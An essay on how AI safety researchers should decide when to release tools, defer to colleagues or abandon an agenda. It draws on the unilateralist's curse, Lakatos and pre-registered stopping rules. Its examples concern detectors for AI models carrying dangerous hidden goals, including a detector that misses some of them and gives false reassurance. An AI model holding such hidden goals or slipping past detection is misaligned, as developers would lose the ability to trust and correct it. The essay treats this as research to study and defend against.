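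Safety research could do harm by speeding up AI development, because methods that make a system do what people want also make it easier to sell. Few people would buy a household robot that occasionally injures a child, so a company that fixes this fault can sell its robots and spend the money on building more capable ones. The fix is still good if the remaining dangers shrink steadily as the research improves. It may be bad if robots seem safe until they suddenly become capable enough to be very dangerous, because the fix will have prevented accidents that would have made the company cautious. A researcher's own effect is smaller if the company would have done the same work without her, as it probably would for faults that customers notice.

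The other common worry is false reassurance. Suppose a developer has 100 models, 10 of which have a dangerous hidden goal. It can't tell which, so it releases only 20, and on average 2 of those are dangerous. Then a researcher gives it a detector that catches 7 of the 10 and raises no false alarms. The developer releases the other 93 models, including the 3 that the detector missed. Each released model is less likely to be dangerous (about 3% rather than 10%), but there are 3 dangerous models in use instead of 2. If the developer had planned to release all 100 anyway, the detector would have kept 7 dangerous models out of use. A critic with this worry may accept everything in the researcher's papers and disagree with her only about how developers behave.

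### When one person is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that well-meaning people will carry out too many harmful projects if any one of them can act alone. Suppose five researchers could each release a tool that would in fact do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it. In general, if N people each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

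P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten researchers it is 65%. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item is worth.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia. He wasn't selfish or especially careless, and he expected the rabbits to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference once Austin acted, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

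Researchers should defer more to colleagues who think their work could do harm than to colleagues who only think it won't help. Someone who works on an agenda that four others think useless spends only their own time, and the field gets to try one more idea. But everyone bears the consequences if that person releases a tool the other four think harmful. Since any one of the five can release the tool, the person with the most optimistic estimate of its value decides what happens. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to get further from the truth, even while its average gets closer.

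A researcher considering such a release should therefore ask how likely the tool is to be safe if she is the only one willing to release it. Suppose the tool is as likely to be safe as harmful, and each of the five researchers judges correctly 90% of the time. Her own favourable verdict puts the odds that it is safe at 9 to 1. Four unfavourable verdicts each divide those odds by 9, leaving 1 to 729. She should consider this case even if she hasn't heard from the other four, because her decision changes the outcome only when none of them releases the tool.

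The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that if everybody reasoned like this and held back, their inaction would no longer show what they thought of the tool, and each would again have a reason to trust her own judgement. The post works out a compromise for people who can't consult one another. In its example, 15 people are considering whether to publish a risky paper, and each judges correctly 75% of the time. Under the compromise, anyone who thinks publication would be good should go ahead with a probability of only about 15%. On these assumptions, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time if all 15 followed their own impressions, and 43% of the time if they used the compromise. A majority vote would wrongly approve it about 2% of the time, so talking to one another is far better than either approach.

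People who can't hold a vote can also require a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues consider projects whose value is typically about one unit above or below zero, and people whose estimates are typically off by about one unit. Someone acting alone should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, the threshold rises to 1. Criticism helps too. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might have morally important experiences, imagines ten organisations that each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful campaign. If criticism from inside and outside cuts that to 3%, the chance that none of them makes the mistake rises from 35% to 74%.

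Few people seem to make these adjustments unprompted. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants generally acted alone too often, going ahead when their own information only slightly favoured acting, even though others might know more. They held back more when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, apparently because they didn't want sole responsibility for a disaster.

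### The most cautious person's veto

The same problem arises when any one of the five researchers can block a useful tool. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is again a 41% chance that at least one will, and the tool is lost. MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, calls this the *bureaucrat's curse*. MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, thought that people in that movement were usually too cautious. He thought that going ahead with a plan felt irresponsible when one person objected strongly, even when it was right to go ahead.

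So the curse is a reason to defer to a majority rather than to whoever is most worried. If the five researchers vote independently, the majority will be wrong about 0.9% of the time, whether the tool is good or bad. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend voting, among other remedies, and summarize this kind of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone who loses the vote can still believe the tool is safe and try to persuade the others.

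*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people invoke the curse to stop projects without having to say what would go wrong, and argues that they should describe a specific harm. The post lists people who did good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and his colleagues concede that much progress began with mavericks, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also think that scholars in past centuries were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them towards the right amount of defiance. Neither side has counted the failures. But the demand for a specific harm is fair, since a researcher can't check or fix a danger that nobody has described.

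The unilateralist's curse matters less where later checks will catch a mistake. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a scientist whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should pass it on, because the drug will go through years of trials designed to find side effects. Armstrong thinks rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies need extra caution, and that future AI involves all three. Most of a safety researcher's daily work is still more like the malaria search, since an experiment on a small model harms nobody and the researcher can abandon it at any time. She needs the group's consent mainly for steps she can't take back, such as publishing a method that could make models more capable or telling a developer that a model is safe.

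### Deadlines

*Scientific Disagreements, Fast Science and Higher-Order Evidence* (Friedman and Šešelja, 2023) discusses research that must guide an urgent decision, when waiting for better evidence could do serious harm. Its example is the spread of COVID-19. In July 2020, 239 scientists published a letter arguing that the virus could spread in tiny droplets that stay in the air, and that people should ventilate buildings and avoid crowding. The World Health Organization considered the evidence weak, and did not accept until October that the virus was spreading this way outside medical settings.

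Friedman and Šešelja argue that the disagreement itself should have changed the WHO's advice. They leave open whether the letter's evidence should have convinced the organisation. Scientists who find the evidence weak can ordinarily suspend judgement until more arrives, but in an emergency they can't, so they have to rely more on the opinions of other experts. Those opinions carry more weight when the experts are numerous, know the subject, come from varied backgrounds, and state their views in a reliable place such as a specialist journal. A 2015 statement on genetically modified crops met these conditions less well. More than 300 people signed it, but they included lawyers and social scientists, whose signatures gave no evidence about whether the food was safe.

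The COVID-19 case is easy in some respects, because the precautions were fairly light and the dissenters turned out to be right. But America's public health agency, whose opinion was also expert opinion, shared the WHO's view for much of that time. Friedman and Šešelja reply that its agreement did not cancel out the dissent of so many specialists. Their argument seems sound for light precautions, but burdensome ones would require stronger dissent. A company about to release a model because a detector found nothing wrong is in a similar position to the WHO. If specialists from several rival agendas warn that such detectors miss certain goals, the company should at least add other safeguards, even if it finds the detector's results more convincing than the warning.

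Choosing an agenda is different, because nobody relies on an agenda on the day a researcher joins it. Deadlines can affect that choice in conflicting ways. If very capable AI is two years away, work that needs ten years is of little use, so researchers have a reason to move to whatever could produce results soon. But if they all move to the same agenda and it fails, they have no time to try another.

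Suppose a field can find out in two years whether an agenda works. Agenda Q has a 0.5 chance of working and agenda R, independently, a 0.3 chance. With four years, everyone can work on Q and then, if it fails, on R, which gives the field a 0.65 chance of success. With only two years, there is no time to try R after Q. Putting everyone on Q gives a 0.5 chance. If researchers split up and each half-sized team keeps 80% of its agenda's chance, the field has a 0.54 chance that at least one agenda works, so splitting is slightly better. If half-sized teams keep only 50%, splitting gives 0.36 and everyone should work on Q. So a short deadline favours the most popular quick agenda when the work needs a large team, but if small teams can do the work, the field can try a second agenda as well.

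A deadline also weakens one of Cocchiaro and Trpin's reasons for holding firm, which is that better evidence is coming. A developer may have to decide before the experiments that would settle a dispute are finished.

AI systems that run experiments could allow more testing before a deadline. Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison suggests that the best of them can already compete with human experts on problems with a clear score. They should make it easier to find out whether a detector works on a new model, but they help much less with disputes about relevance, where people first have to agree on what to measure. When experiments are easy to run, it is also easier to fool oneself, because a researcher looking for a reason to continue can keep testing until something succeeds by luck.

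### Predictions and excuses

Every agenda has failures, so a failed experiment isn't enough to show that a researcher should stop. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought all scientific theories face "an ocean of counterexamples". In a talk that LSE's *Science and pseudoscience overview and transcript* summarises, he proposed judging a research programme by whether it successfully predicts striking, unexpected facts. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return at the end of 1758, and it did.

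Lakatos described a research programme as a *hard core* of central claims surrounded by a *protective belt* of lesser assumptions, which scientists adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is *progressive* if each adjustment predicts something new and some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the adjustments only explain away failures.

The same adjustment after a failed result can merely protect a research agenda or lead to new knowledge. Suppose a researcher's detector works on small models but misses the hidden goals in a larger one, and she suggests that larger models store goals in later layers. If she doesn't test this idea, she has protected her agenda and learned nothing. But her suggestion also implies that a detector trained on later layers will work on other large models. If she tests this on a model she has never studied and the detector works, she has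 learned something about networks in general from the failure. Her critics can check for this pattern without deciding whether the agenda is right, by asking whether she stated her predictions before she saw the results.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend called Lakatos's view "anarchism in disguise" because it never requires scientists to abandon a degenerating programme for a progressive one, as PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* recounts. This is a fair criticism of the view as a rule for when to stop. A programme can recover after years of decline, as continental drift did, and Lakatos's test sets no limit on how long to wait. Like Laudan's test, it also can't settle a dispute about relevance. A researcher can use Lakatos's test to notice that her programme is degenerating, but she needs something else to decide when to leave it.

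### How long to persist after setbacks

People often give up on hard projects because they lose confidence that more effort will succeed. Morton and Paul therefore argue in *Grit* that perseverance takes both willpower and what they call *epistemic resilience*, a way of reasoning that keeps a person from losing confidence too easily after setbacks. Roughly, a gritty person wants stronger evidence than a detached observer would before she concludes that she will fail. Morton and Paul think this can be rational to some extent, depending partly on whether the person faces severe poverty or oppression.

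A calculation shows why some patience makes sense. Suppose an agenda that will eventually succeed has a bad year 60% of the time, and one that will fail has a bad year 90% of the time. A researcher who gives her agenda a 30% chance of success should lower that only to 22% after one bad year. If she quits whenever the first year is bad, she will abandon 60% of the good agendas she tries. If she quits only after three bad years in a row, she will have abandoned only 22% of the good ones by the end of year three, but she will still be working on 27% of the bad ones. Whether the extra patience is worth it depends on how much she could achieve elsewhere in those years.

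This justifies waiting before she acts, but she can still change her mind promptly. After three bad years her credence should be about 0.11, and she can say so while she finishes her current experiment. Morton and Paul allow the belief itself to be resilient, which may help a runner finish a marathon. Such resilience is riskier for a safety researcher, because developers and funders may act on what she tells them. She can also find motivation that doesn't distort her credence, such as curiosity about the result or the thought that a small chance of success would be worth a great deal.

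### Writing the conditions down first

Stopping a research programme is often harder than starting one, because salaries and reputations soon depend on the work, and the people best able to judge it are the ones doing it. Continuing a doubtful agenda is therefore less safe than it may seem. MacAskill observes that bad charities, unlike unprofitable companies, don't go out of business if donors keep paying. He praises No Lean Season, a global poverty charity, as a rare exception. It shut down and published its reasons after a randomised trial found less benefit than it had hoped for and it had to part with a partner organisation.

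A researcher can make the decision to stop easier by writing down, before she starts, what result would make her stop and by what date. She will then judge the result by a standard she chose before she knew it. The condition has to be specific, because "stop if progress is disappointing" will never force anyone to stop. It helps to agree on the wording with a critic, as opponents do in adversarial collaborations, so that neither of them can explain away an unwelcome result. She can change the condition later if she learns that it is a bad test, but she should record the change and her reason before she sees the result.

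### One agenda from doubt to decision

Suppose that in January three colleagues tell the researcher to stop looking for hidden goals in small models. The first says that goals people plant on purpose are nothing like the goals a capable model might pick up by accident. The second makes the same argument but got it from the first, so the researcher counts the two as one rejection and lowers her credence from 0.30 to 0.18. The third thinks the researcher's detector is good enough to be dangerous, because developers will treat a clean result as proof of safety.

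She decides separately whether to release a free detection tool. Unlike her experiments, the tool could mislead a developer, and she can't take it back once people have copies. Four other groups could release something similar, so she asks each of them to judge the plan privately before they discuss it, and agrees to accept the majority's decision. Three of the five, including her, vote to withhold the tool until somebody has measured how often it misses accidental goals, and she continues her research.

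Next she works out when to leave. In the earlier comparison with a rival agenda, she would add more by moving once her credence fell below 0.10. She would be a beginner there and perhaps 90% as useful as the others, so she lowers the threshold to 0.09. She expects developers to need reliable detectors within about three years, and gives herself one of those years. She and the first colleague then agree on two tests and estimate how likely each is to succeed.

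| Test | What counts as success | Chance if the agenda would help | Chance if it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Finds at least 14 of 20 goals planted by another group | 80% | 50% |
| December | Finds at least 6 of 10 goals that models picked up by accident | 80% | 20% |

The December test is the stronger one because it bears directly on the colleague's objection. Success in June would raise her credence to 0.26, and success in December would then raise it to 0.58. If she fails either test, her credence will fall to about 0.08 and she will stop. She has only about a 20% chance of passing both, so she begins the year expecting to stop by the end of it. Once, if a test fails and she thinks she knows why, she may spend up to four weeks testing a new prediction that follows from her explanation.

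In June the detector finds 16 of the 20 planted goals. In December it finds 2 of the 10 accidental ones. She suspects that accidental goals are spread over more layers of the network than planted ones, and predicts that a detector that reads every layer will find at least 6 in a fresh set of 10. If this success is also four times as likely when the agenda would help as when it wouldn't, it would bring her credence back to 0.26, so the test is worth a few weeks. AI systems build and run the new detector in nine days, and it finds 3 of the 10.

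She stops, though there is still a small chance the agenda would have helped. She publishes the failures along with the explanation that didn't work, gives her code to a colleague who wants to continue, and joins the rival agenda. She also writes down that she would return if any group built a detector that found most of the accidental goals in models the group had never seen. The first colleague was right about accidental goals, at least in these models, but in January neither of them had evidence to show it.
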